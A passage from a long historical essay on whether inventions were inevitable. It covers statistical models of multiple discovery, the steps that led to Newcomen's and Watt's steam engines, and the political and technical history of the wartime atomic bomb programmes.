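Potter found at least one kind of rival for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 (38%), a rival succeeded or came close. The overall share changed little from 1800 to 1970 and was roughly the same for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

Potter's figures seem to differ from Clancy's mostly because they sampled different things. Potter looked only at inventions that changed history, and important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein's data show this for proteins. The most popular group of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had worked out averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the yearly chance of a rival publishing an important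 idea is 10% instead of 2–3%, the chance that no rival publishes it for twenty years falls to 12%.

Potter's definition is also looser. The patent office considers who was first only when two applicants claim substantially the same thing, while Potter counts even an unbuilt design or a failed attempt. He also sets no limit on the time between rivals. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper in the 45 years before Cyrus McCormick operated his in 1831. Clancy's estimates for science, by contrast, cover only rivals who overlap within a single project or year.

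The two sets of figures are compatible, and both are evidence against the strongest claims. Potter used a generous definition and a sample of famous inventions, yet found no rival for 45% of them. That is hard to reconcile with Lemley's "almost all", unless many rivals left no record.

### The inventions that nobody made

All these rates describe inventions that somebody made. An invention that was possible in 1850 but that nobody thought of until 1950 would be better evidence about inevitability in 1850, but no sample from 1850 will include it. A statistical model can roughly estimate how many such cases there might be.

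The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching up to grab one of a thousand apples on a tree. The apples stand for possible inventions and the men for inventors. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly k hands on them is approximately

μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

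This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. Here μ is 1, so about 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. Of the 632 apples that someone picks, 264 (42%) have more than one hand on them. An observer who saw only the picked apples would find many multiples and might conclude that every ripe apple gets picked, although 37% are still on the tree.

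The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the model in papers published in 1978 and 1979. He argued that chance can explain much of the pattern that sociologists had attributed to the spirit of the age. If he is right, many people trying many things is enough to produce a high rate of multiples, whether or not each invention was bound to appear when it did.

Potter did not fit this model to his data, but the fit is simple to calculate. The model implies that, among inventions that somebody makes, the share with two or more inventors is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1). A share of 38% gives a μ of about 0.9, and a share of 55% gives about 1.4.

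| Average inventors per possible invention (μ) | Missed in the period | Multiples among those made | Chance that a given inventor has a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (fits Potter's 38%) | 41% | 38% | 59% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 1.4 (fits Potter's 55%) | 24% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 95% |

Potter's 38% includes only successes and near-successes, so the corresponding 41% is the share of possible inventions that nobody achieved or nearly achieved. His 55% also includes failures and descriptions, so the 24% is the share that nobody seriously attempted or described.

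The last column is higher than the share of multiples because it counts inventors instead of inventions, and each multiple has at least two inventors. When μ is 1, a randomly chosen inventor has a 63% chance of having a rival who makes the same thing in the same period, but a randomly chosen finished invention has only a 42% chance of being a multiple. The first figure is the relevant one for asking whether Bell was replaceable, and the second for asking whether the telephone had more than one inventor.

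An invention missed in one period can still be made later. If conditions stay the same for a second period of equal length, the share of inventions that nobody has made falls from 37% to 14%, and after a third it falls to 5%. Like the model of competing teams, this model implies that eventual success is likely if people keep trying, but it gives much less support to the claim that someone would have made each invention at about the time it appeared.

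### How far to trust the model

The calculation assumes that all possible inventions are equally difficult, that inventors work independently, and that they all have the same fixed period to succeed. None of this is true of Potter's sample, which covers 170 years and inventions that vary greatly in difficulty.

Ogburn and Thomas's list offers a partial check on the first two assumptions. In the model, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets equals μ/3, so μ can be estimated without knowing how many singletons there were. About 35 triplets and 90 doublets give a μ of roughly 1.2. With that value, the model predicts about 150 singletons, which the list leaves out, and about 130 discoveries that nobody made. It also predicts only about three entries with five or more names, but the list has thirteen. Six of these record disputed claims, such as the nine men named for the telescope.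 The other seven still suggest that inventors crowd around some problems or borrow from each other more than the model allows.

Unequal difficulty can make the result very misleading. Suppose half of all possible inventions are obvious and attract an average of two inventors each, while the other half are obscure and attract an average of 0.1. Multiples then make up 62% of the inventions made. Anyone who assumed equal difficulty would infer that people had missed about 18% of what was possible, but the true figure is 52%. Almost all the multiples come from the obvious half, so they tell us nothing about the obscure half.

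Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, since few people look for them in advance. Potter replies that his sample includes such cases, for example electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence because he has not separated these cases from inventions whose value was obvious from the start. The sample also includes only the overlooked ideas that somebody had found by 1970, and the fragile ones are the most likely to be missing.

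### How many people have to try

Merton saw that his own hypothesis depends on how much effort goes into a problem. He wrote that the "inevitability" of multiples "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists of what ability it takes to make success likely within a given time.

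Merton warned that if officials who fund research cut the number of teams working on a problem to one, because they tend to regard a second team as waste, a discovery that many competitors would almost certainly have made may not be made, at least for some time. He thought duplication could be wasteful on routine problems but valuable on fundamental ones, where any one team is likely to fail.

Duplication also makes it harder for a discovery to be lost. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in the 1860s and few people noticed. Three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900, and biologists then took them up. Merton argues that later discoveries still matter because an earlier one has no effect on science until other scientists notice it. The Mendel case supports the view that someone would have discovered the laws of heredity eventually. It also shows that the timing can vary widely,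 since biology went without the laws for more than thirty years after Mendel published them.

Merton's account also allows for genius. He held that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. In the model of competing teams, a genius is a team with a high success rate. If one person has a 20% yearly rate and five others have 5% each, the expected wait for the first success is 2.2 years. The genius is replaceable in the sense that someone still succeeds without them, but the expected wait nearly doubles, to four years.

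The history of the reaper can therefore support either side. The thirty or more attempts show that many people saw the need and kept trying, which made eventual success likely. But the attempts go back to at least 1786, and Patrick Bell's machine, one of the first that worked well enough for farmers to use, dates from 1828, so the need, the idea and plenty of willing inventors did not guarantee quick success. For rival claimants to the steam engine and the nuclear chain reaction, it likewise matters whether they would have succeeded as well as whether they had the idea.

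### Civilisations that developed apart

Kelly offers three kinds of evidence for inevitability. The first is simultaneous invention, and the second is that people on different continents developed similar technologies in a similar order. The third is that some modern technologies improve along paths that are hard to stop or divert. The usual example is the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, but it's weak evidence about whether such a trend can be stopped, because chipmakers were doing all they could to keep it going.

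Evidence from separate continents avoids the problem of hidden contact between inventors, which is why the founders of Mechanize use the Aztecs as an example. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the populations of the Americas and Europe had been almost entirely separate for more than ten thousand years, yet the Spanish found cities, markets, irrigation, taxes and professional priests. Neither population could have copied these from the other, so it seems that large human societies tend to develop farming and city life.

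These similarities are looser than those in the lists, though, and the dates are far apart. The Aztecs were not smelting iron when the Spanish conquered them, more than two thousand years after people in the Near East had begun to. The similarities are evidence that separate societies tend to develop the same broad capabilities, though not necessarily in the same millennium. There are also few independent cases, because only a few regions developed for long without contact.

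Drago replies to the Mechanize essay with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica made small figurines that rolled on wheels, so they understood the principle, but they did not use wheels for transport. A defender of inevitability can answer that a prerequisite was missing, because they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart. That explains the absence of carts, but a wheelbarrow needs no animal. The defender may add that steep ground or a lack of good roads made wheelbarrows useless. That may be true, but P1 could then be circular in the same way as P3, unless its defenders list the prerequisites of an invention before they check which societies had them.

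In the twentieth century, wars and political rivalry separated scientists for shorter periods, and the evidence from these separations gives less support to inevitability. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike in each year of the war, although scientists should have kept studying much the same things if discoveries followed a single path. The comparison was of topics, not results, so some of the divergence may reflect different wartime needs.

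The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also reviews, found that Soviet mathematicians had developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the United States who might help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But it's unclear whether American mathematics as a whole suffered much from the separation. The most important ideas may have crossed the border, or Americans may have discovered them independently.

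Clancy thinks the main body of knowledge would have developed in much the same way under different circumstances, though the details could easily have been different. He suggests testing this by taking the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and counting how many have an American counterpart. A high count would be better evidence for inevitability than a list of simultaneous discoveries, because researchers would choose the papers before knowing whether anyone else had made the same discovery.

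## Would the steam engine have been invented anyway?

"Steam-engine time" is a common shorthand for the idea that the steam engine had to appear when it did. The phrase comes from *Lo!* (1931), by Charles Fort, an American who collected reports of frogs falling from the sky and other events he thought scientists ignored. *Time* magazine called him a "professional anti-scientist" in a review reprinted in Kook Science's *Lo! (1931 book)*. Fort compared a society to a tree, which cannot blossom before blossom-time, and wrote that it "cannot find out the use of steam engines, until comes steam-engine-time". (Roughly) Daily quotes the engineer Robert Thurston, who decades earlier thought that a great invention was an accumulation of small ones and grew as trees do.

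Fort claimed only that no society can have the steam engine too early. People who repeat his phrase usually add that once the time has come, somebody will build one, which is P1. Early failures are evidence for Fort's claim, but P1 requires evidence that other people would have succeeded if the actual inventors had not. It also requires a way to recognise steam-engine time without relying on the arrival of a steam engine, which means examining the prerequisites one by one.

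### The steps to Newcomen's engine

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from bent nozzles. It was an aeolipile, a vessel that boils water and blows the steam out through a narrow opening. Heilbroner called Hero's device a toy, but the historian Anton Howes (2022), in *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, shows that simpler aeolipiles were practical tools. Craftsmen pointed the steam jet at a lamp flame to make a blowtorch for bending glass and working metal. From the fifteenth century, engineers also suggested aiming the jet at a small turbine to turn a roasting spit. In 1629, Giovanni Branca drew a version that would drive a pair of pestles, though according to the University of Houston he never built it.

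The idea of getting work from steam was therefore never lost, but for some 1,600 years after Hero, people had no way to get much force out of it. A reader of Howes's essay cited an estimate that Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque than an aeolipile. Howes replied that the estimate was for the aeolipile's spinning ball, though he suspected that a steam jet aimed at a turbine was also very weak.

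The solution was to use air pressure. In the early 1640s, Evangelista Torricelli in Florence used a tube of mercury to show that the atmosphere has weight. Its pressure can hold up a column of mercury about 76 centimetres high, or a column of water about 10.3 metres high. Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, made an air pump around 1650. He removed the air from under a piston so that the atmosphere pushed it down, and by 1672 he had lifted 1,200 kilograms this way. Blaise Pascal in France and Robert Boyle in England also studied air pressure, so this knowledge did not depend on any one person.

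Pumping the air out from under a piston by hand takes as much work as the piston gives back. Christiaan Huygens and his assistant Denis Papin tried exploding gunpowder under the piston instead. Some of the hot gas escaped through valves, and the rest left a partial vacuum as it cooled, but residue from the powder built up after a few strokes. Papin's small cylinder of 1690 used steam, but he had to heat and cool the whole cylinder for each stroke.

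In Thomas Savery's pump of 1698, the operator filled a vessel with steam and then cooled it with water. As the steam condensed, the outside air pushed water up a pipe into the vessel, and fresh steam then drove the water higher. In practice, the suction raised water less than 9 metres, so the boiler had to sit deep inside the mine. Every further 10 metres required roughly another atmosphere of steam pressure, and Savery's boilers and pipes could not withstand much pressure. APS's *July 2, 1698* (2018) recounts that in 1702 he sent a prospectus called *The Miner's Friend* to mine managers across England, but the industry was slow to respond. The pump sold better to owners of large houses who wanted running water.

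Savery had several rivals. The Spanish engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had tried to force water out of mines with steam in the first decade of the 1600s. Papin was experimenting with a steam pump in Germany in 1698, the year of Savery's patent. *How Innovation Works* describes the letters he exchanged with the philosopher Leibniz that summer about raising water by fire. Papin already hoped to use the invention to power boats.

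Newcomen's engine avoided Savery's problem with depth because it stood at the surface and pulled on rods that could reach far down the shaft. According to the University of Houston, the 1712 engine raised about 130 gallons a minute from 150 feet (46 metres) down, an output of roughly five and a half horsepower. Linda Hall Library's *Thomas Savery* says mine operators preferred it because it ran at low pressure and would not explode. Savery's patent was broad enough to cover Newcomen's engine, so the two men became partners.

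There is no clear record of a second team close to building a working piston engine for mines in 1712. Papin understood the principle but never built a full-sized machine. Savery's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1733, may have discouraged British rivals, but it had no force abroad. Newcomen may also have drawn on earlier work. Howes thinks he may well have read Papin's 1687 book in English, while older accounts say he saw Savery's pump at Cornish tin mines. According to a friend, Newcomen found his best improvement by accident, when solder melted and let cold water leak into the cylinder, where it condensed the steam almost at once.

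Watt's separate condenser came more than fifty years after Newcomen's engine of 1712. Humphrey Gainsborough, a clergyman and brother of the painter, claimed to have thought of it independently, so Watt may not have been its only inventor. But the waste it reduced had been obvious from the start, so people took decades to invent the condenser even though they needed a better engine and had many working ones to study.

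### The case that someone would have built it

By 1700 the relevant science was widely known among educated people in Italy, France, the Netherlands, England and the German states. Torricelli's experiment was more than half a century old. Savery and Papin were both trying to use fire to raise water, and Newcomen was working on an engine within a few years of them. Mines in many countries were flooding as they went deeper, and their owners were paying for large teams of horses to pump out the water. If Savery had died young, Papin or Newcomen could have continued their work without him.

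Kitsikopoulos (2017) calls Britain a "very unlikely candidate" for the invention in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*. His earlier book, *Innovation and Technological Diffusion* (2016), traces the revival of interest in steam to sixteenth-century Italy and says it spread quickly to France and more slowly to England and the German lands. A Spanish naval captain, Blasco de Garay, claimed in 1543 to have a machine that could move ships without wind, though few details survive. If several countries had a head start on Britain, the invention did not depend on British ideas.

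The evidence that someone else would have invented the steam engine is uneven. Many people knew about air pressure and several tried to use steam, but Newcomen and his partner John Calley may have been the only ones close to a machine that could drain a deep mine. The model of competing teams implies that losing the only team delays an invention much longer than losing one of six.

### Whether the science was necessary

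The historian Eugene Ferguson called the work on air pressure from Galileo to Papin an "indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine. Howes used to tell much the same story but now doubts it because of a book that the French engineer Salomon de Caus published in 1615, almost thirty years before Torricelli's discovery.

De Caus described a fountain powered by the sun. During the day, sunlight heats copper vessels partly full of water, and the expanding air and vapour push the water up through a pipe. At night the vessels cool and draw more water up from a cistern below. De Caus wrongly thought this happened because nature does not allow a vacuum, but the machine still used air pressure. He included a recipe for cement to fix lenses into the copper, and Howes takes this as a sign that he built at least one model.

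Others had also used changes in air pressure without understanding them. The Roots of Progress describes a curved glass tube of water that warned its owner of storms, which the Dutchman Cornelis Drebbel almost certainly invented. Air pressure falls before a storm, so the water level shifts. Such weather-glasses were appearing in northern Europe in the 1610s.

Howes argues that someone could have developed de Caus's fountain into Savery's pump, and then into an engine like Newcomen's, without the science in between. This is plausible for the pump, which works on nearly the same principle, but more doubtful for the piston engine, because the fountain completed one cycle a day while a Newcomen engine made about a dozen strokes a minute. An inventor would have needed a reason to believe that a faster and much larger machine could lift heavy loads, and Guericke's demonstrations provided that reason.

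If Howes is right, the steam engine needed less science than previously thought, which makes it more likely that someone would have built it eventually. But it would also mean that the prerequisites of Savery's pump were in place by 1615, 83 years before the pump appeared, which weakens the claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. The journalist Derek Thompson concluded from Howes's series that people so seldom try to improve things that easy inventions can wait for decades or centuries.

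### Fuel and wages

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the main obstacle was the cost of running the engine. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that early engines were so wasteful that they paid only where coal was nearly free and labour was expensive. By his figures, an engine of the early eighteenth century burned about 45 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower it produced, which means it turned roughly half of one per cent of the coal's energy into useful work. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the best pumping engines burned about 2 pounds.

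The table adds common estimates for two engines in between. It also shows how much fuel each engine would burn in a day if it matched the power of Newcomen's 1712 engine and ran nonstop. The last column gives the highest coal price at which each engine's fuel would cost no more than the muscle power it replaced, relative to the price for the earliest engine, which is set at 1. These prices ignore the cost of the engine itself.

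| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Coal per day at 5.5 horsepower | Highest affordable coal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen | 45 lb | 2.7 tonnes | 1 |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 17.6 lb | 1.1 tonnes | 2.6 |
| Watt, 1770s | 8.8 lb | 0.5 tonnes | 5.1 |
| Best pumping engines, mid-nineteenth century | 2 lb | 0.1 tonnes | 22.5 |

A coal mine could afford to burn nearly three tonnes a day because it had heaps of small coal that nobody wanted to buy. Carting coal was so expensive that the same engine might not be worth running a few miles away. Allen argues that French or Italian inventors may have been as clever as British ones but had little reason to spend years on a machine that nobody near them could afford to run. Once British engineers had made the engine cheaper to fuel, it was worth running almost anywhere.

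Other historians dispute Allen's wage data. Judy Stephenson (2018) found that the London building records behind much of it show what contractors charged their clients, and that workers received some 20–30% less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) found that women who spun thread by hand earned very little, which undermines Allen's claim that high wages encouraged the invention of spinning machines. Allen defended his thesis against both criticisms. The gap between British and foreign wages would remain after Stephenson's correction if contractors abroad took a similar share.

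The dispute over British wages matters less for the steam engine than for spinning. Newcomen's machine competed mainly with horses, and the price of coal varied far more from place to place than wages did. If British wages had been a quarter lower, the engine would have been somewhat less attractive at a coal mine, but moving it away from the mine could have multiplied its fuel bill several times. So the argument about coal can hold even if Allen is wrong about wages.

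### Why Rome had no steam engine

The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, similarly argues that even if someone had handed the Romans the plans for a Newcomen engine, they could not have built it without developing new technologies or casting every part in bronze, and would have had no profitable use for it. European governments had spent three centuries competing to make better cannon, which are strong metal cylinders closed at one end. The Romans had no cannon and no reason to learn to make such cylinders.

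The Romans had no deep coal mines either. They burned some coal but relied mostly on wood and charcoal, and the deep mines they drained were mostly for precious metals. In England, forest covered only about 15% of the land by the year 1000 and later as little as 5%. From the sixteenth century, households turned to coal for heating and cooking, and miners dug deeper once they had used up the seams near the surface. By the late 1600s, England had mines that were flooding and cheap fuel right beside them.

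Devereaux also argues that the whole Industrial Revolution was contingent. Steam engines could change the economy only when they had something to drive besides pumps, and Britain had a huge textile industry in which spinning was the bottleneck. He asks what would have happened if Spain or Portugal had controlled India and its cotton. The cotton might then have gone to places where few people used coal, and the textile industry might not have grown where steam engines were available to power it.

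Devereaux's account explains well why Rome had no engine, but it is less convincing as an argument that no other route was possible. Devereaux says he cannot rule one out, but *Why didn't the Roman Empire have an industrial revolution?* objects that he gives the possibility no weight. *Romae Industriae* points to Rome's large cities, long-distance trade, centuries of rising incomes and advances in hydraulics and metallurgy, and asks which missing condition held it back. Because there is only one original industrial revolution to study, it is hard to tell which conditions were necessary and which happened to be present. A reader of Devereaux's essay noted that someone who knew only about ancient Mesopotamia might conclude that farming requires wheat. Farming began independently in several places, some of which grew maize or potatoes instead.

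Devereaux's claim that the first customers had to be coal mines is also too strong. Cornwall has no coal, but owners of its tin and copper mines bought Newcomen engines and shipped coal in from Wales. Fuel prices mattered, since they installed few engines until Parliament lifted the duty on that coal in 1741. But a mine without local coal could afford to run an engine if its metal was valuable enough and shipping coal by sea was cheap enough.

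### How the answer changes with the starting date

In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) argues that lists of multiples (inventions made independently by several people) show less than Merton and others thought. They show that an invention was probable given what its inventors knew, but not that anyone was bound to have that knowledge. He therefore asks three questions about any invention: how likely people were to gain the knowledge it rests on, how likely someone was to turn that knowledge into a technique, and how likely others were to adopt the technique.

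The point about knowledge can be written as a formula. Let E be the event that someone builds a steam engine and K the event that people come to understand air pressure and condensation. Then

P(E) = P(E given K) × P(K) + P(E without K) × P(not K)

Suppose that in 1400 there was a 10% chance that people would gain the scientific knowledge K, and that an engine was 90% likely with it and 5% likely without it. The overall chance of an engine would have been 13.5%. By 1700 people had the knowledge, so the chance would have risen to 90%. These numbers are only illustrations, but with them a historian who called the engine unlikely as of 1400 and one who called it likely as of 1700 could both be right. De Caus matters because the chance in 1400 depends heavily on how likely an engine was without the science. If that likelihood was 50% instead of 5%, the overall chance would have been 54%.

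Mokyr also points out that a series of probable steps can have an uncertain outcome. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance, given the one before, have only a 60% chance of all happening. This calculation assumes that one missed step prevents the invention. If people get a second chance at each step with the same odds, the figure rises to about 98%. Inventors often get second chances, as the long series of attempts to raise water by fire suggests.

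Mokyr tests his view on China, where people understood a good deal about steam. A Chinese author wrote in the second century BC that a vessel of boiling water makes a sound like thunder when sunk in a well, probably because the steam condenses. In 1313 Wang Chen described a bellows built like a piston steam engine working in reverse. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz concludes that the Chinese had the basics. Mokyr thinks it unlikely that they would have built an engine without Europe, because nothing came of this knowledge for nearly two thousand years, whereas Europeans had working models half a century after Torricelli. But he concedes that early engines needed so little theory that he cannot rule it out.

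Anaesthesia is his best example of knowledge that people failed to use. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and patients had every reason to want pain relief during surgery. In 1799 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that surgeons might use nitrous oxide to relieve pain. Yet the first operation under ether took place in 1842, three centuries after the substance was first made.

Even Mokyr thinks that by 1688 European scientific culture was so well established that a small change to history would not have prevented the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks a small change before then could have prevented it, such as a complete Mongol conquest of Europe after the battle of Legnica in 1241.

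### Britain without coal

Suppose that Britain's coal had lain too deep for anyone to reach, but that everything else was the same in 1550. British households would have had to import fuel, burn peat or use less heat. Torricelli, Guericke and Huygens did their work on the Continent and would probably have done much the same. Papin might still have made his small cylinder. The five claims about inevitability would then fare very differently:

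1. **Someone would have made it eventually.** This claim probably survives. Miners around Liège, in what is now Belgium, also dug for coal and had trouble with water, and they bought a Newcomen engine around 1720. China, Germany and North America had large coalfields too.
2. **Someone would have made it at about the time it appeared.** This becomes unlikely. The Liège mines were a much smaller market than Britain's, and Newcomen spent about a decade developing his engine with British mines in mind. A delay of several decades seems reasonable, though nobody can calculate it.
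3. **It would have had the form it had.** This claim looks weaker still. Newcomen's design suits a place where fuel is almost worthless. Where fuel was dear, inventors might have put their effort into small steam pumps or better waterwheels until someone found a more efficient kind of engine.
4. **People would have used it widely.** This fails for the eighteenth century, since most of the engines that people actually bought then would have been too expensive to run. It could become true later, if an efficient engine arrived by another route.
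5. **No choice could have prevented it.** Removing the coal does not test this claim, because geology is not a choice. No government seriously tried to stop the steam engine, so its history has little to say about whether one could have. The thought experiment does show that early steam power depended heavily on one industry in one country, which would have made it easier to obstruct than if the customers had been spread across Europe.

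A defender of inevitability could object that removing Britain's coal is too large a change for a fair counterfactual, because coal was a prerequisite and P1 only covers cases where the prerequisites are in place. The objection is correct, but it narrows P1. If cheap coal beside a flooded mine is a prerequisite, then P1 implies only that the engine was likely in a country that already had almost everything needed for it. In 1712 that was Britain and perhaps the area around Liège.

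### An idea, a working machine and a machine worth buying

In the first century, Hero had the idea of making steam do work. De Caus probably had a small working machine in 1615, and Savery certainly had one by 1698. In 1712, Newcomen sold the first engine that a deep mine could use profitably. Factories had no suitable engine until the 1780s, when Watt adapted his to turn a shaft smoothly. The group of people close to succeeding shrank at each stage up to Newcomen's, from engineers all over Europe who had read Hero to perhaps only Newcomen and Calley.

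Other inventions were also possible long before they were useful. (Roughly) Daily summarises a later exercise in which Brian Potter asked Claude, an AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. For 64%, the earliest plausible date was no more than 50 years before the actual one, but by the average estimates, 30 arrived over a century late and eight over a thousand years late. Some of the longest delays were for early versions that barely worked. Carpenters in antiquity could have built the dandy horse, a wooden two-wheeler that riders pushed along with their feet, but a practical bicycle needed nineteenth-century manufacturing.

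Potter doesn't vouch for the accuracy of the estimates, and his list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made. Still, the estimates suggest that delays have become shorter. All but one of the 30 longest delays ended before 1900, and all 60 inventions made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of when Claude judged that they became straightforward to make. The steam engine's slow start may therefore be a poor guide to how long a modern invention would be delayed.

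Buyers also affect which inventions come next. Watt thought of the separate condenser after the University of Glasgow asked him to repair its model of a Newcomen engine. The university owned the model because Newcomen's engines were famous after fifty years of sales to mine owners. If the engine of 1712 had worked but found no customers, Watt would have had no model to repair, and Smeaton would have had few engines to measure and improve.

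## Would the atomic bomb have been built anyway?

Newcomen could sell his engine to mine owners, but an atomic bomb needed a government to pay for it. Whether someone else would have built one therefore depends partly on physics, which many people understood, and partly on what governments would have decided. Ord's report helps separate these factors because it divides the bomb's development into steps and records which countries completed each one. Historians dispute some of its details, especially on Germany.

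### The steps and their alternatives

Ord arranges the prerequisites in a diagram, in which some steps are all required and others are alternatives. The three requirements at the top are the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and the development of a weapon. Development then splits into two alternatives, a uranium-235 bomb and a plutonium bomb, and a country needed only one.

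There were five complete routes to a bomb, three through uranium-235 and two through plutonium. Engineers could separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, by using magnets to sort atoms by weight, or by gas diffusion, pumping the gas through a porous barrier that lets lighter molecules through slightly more often. They could make plutonium in a reactor that used either graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as its moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium.

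| Step | Alternatives | What held programmes back |
|---|---|---|
| Fission and the chain reaction | None | Very little, once Hahn had published |
| Major political commitment | None | Only the United States made one during the war |
| Enough uranium-235 | Centrifuges, magnets or gas diffusion | The work was enormous, and the Americans gave up on centrifuges |
| Enough plutonium | Graphite or heavy-water reactor | Britain and Germany rejected graphite; Soviet designers chose a poor reactor layout |
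| A weapon design | Gun for uranium-235, implosion for plutonium | Implosion was extremely difficult |

Ord grades each step as easy, medium, hard or extreme. Nearly every major power could take an easy step in less than a year, while some powers failed at a medium one or lost years on it. A hard step needed about a year of concerted effort by the best people in the world. An extreme one needed either many years of research worldwide or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He based the grades partly on how long each step took and how many programmes failed at it. For implosion, he had only one programme to judge from, because no other got that far during the war.

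Alternatives make success more likely, but they cannot make up for a missing required step. Suppose a fully funded programme had a 60% chance of finishing each kind of bomb during the war, independently of the other. It would have an 84% chance of finishing at least one. If the chance of full funding was 30%, the overall chance would be only 25%. A third kind of bomb with the same odds would raise it to 28%, while doubling the chance of funding would raise it to 50%. These numbers are made up, but in any calculation of this kind the political decision matters more than an extra technical route.

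### What many scientists could see

The physics is the best evidence that the bomb was inevitable. Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and for four years nobody understood what had happened. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus was breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. By the time Hahn discovered fission, others were close. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence as saying that his colleague Philip Abelson had been about to discover it. Lawrence thought that if the Germans had kept fission secret, the Americans would have found it within weeks.

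Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. This shows that once fission was known, the idea didn't depend on any one physicist. But because all three were responding to the same discovery, they are not three separate pieces of evidence that a bomb was coming. Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep quiet but failed to persuade Joliot-Curie's team, and Ord thinks nobody could have contained the idea once the French had published.

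Scientists in several countries also worked out that a reactor would make a new element suitable for a bomb, later named plutonium. Ord dates this conclusion to May 1940 in the United States, July 1940 in Germany and early 1941 in Britain. The German result relied partly on American work. According to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker first had a different, short-lived element in mind, and corrected his mistake because of an American paper published in June 1940.

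Counting the American committee, five governments had programmes within about two years of the discovery. Germany was moderately committed by 1939 and Britain by 1940. Japan had about 100 researchers at work soon after 1941. The Soviet Union started an official programme in 1939, gave it a much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists.

Wellerstein argues that the bomb would probably have appeared at about the same time without Albert Einstein, the person the public most often credits with it. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy equivalent to a given mass, but not a way to release that energy. Physicists can calculate the energy of fission without the equation, from the electrical repulsion that drives the two halves of the nucleus apart. Einstein also contributed little to the experiments on radioactivity and the 1932 discovery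 of the neutron, which led to the discovery of fission.

His letter to Roosevelt may not have mattered much either. The president had already heard about fission, and the committee formed after the letter had concluded by early 1941 that a bomb was possible but unlikely to come soon. Ord gives the letter more weight, and credits Szilard, who organised it, with the largest role in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein admits that nobody can be sure what would have happened without a particular person. But his argument is convincing on the physics, where other people were working on the same problems.

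### Only one government paid for it

Of the five programmes, only the American one produced a bomb during the war. In 1944, its most expensive year, the programme took about 0.4% of American GDP. Ord estimates that its full cost equalled nine days of American war spending, or about a third of what the country spent on military clothing. Scientific work made up only 8% of the total. Most of the rest paid for factories, including the uranium-235 separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which took 60% of the total.

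The United States could easily afford this in wartime, yet for three years it barely tried. The programme spent $15 million from October 1939 to September 1942, less than a hundredth of what it spent in the next three years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein’s Interview* (2013), Wellerstein says that in 1941 James Conant, the president of Harvard and later one of the programme's leaders, still wanted physicists to work on more useful things such as radar.

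British scientists persuaded the Americans that an atomic bomb was practical. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working in Birmingham, calculated that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode if fast neutrons split its atoms. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need slow neutrons, in which case heat would blow the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to a British committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical.

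The British sent a copy to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Lawrence about the results, and Lawrence and others pressed the government to act. Ord and Wellerstein both think it unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British programme. General Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without it there would probably have been no bomb for Hiroshima.

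Oliphant was easier to replace than the report he came to promote. The British wanted American help, so if he had stayed at home, they might have sent someone else a few months later. But with that delay, the war could have ended before the bomb was ready.

The MAUD report also persuaded the Americans partly because it underestimated how hard the bomb would be to build. The MAUD report put the cost of a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times as much. Wellerstein points out that the sceptics in Washington had been right about the difficulty. If the British estimate had been more accurate, the American government might have gone on treating the bomb as a project for after the war.

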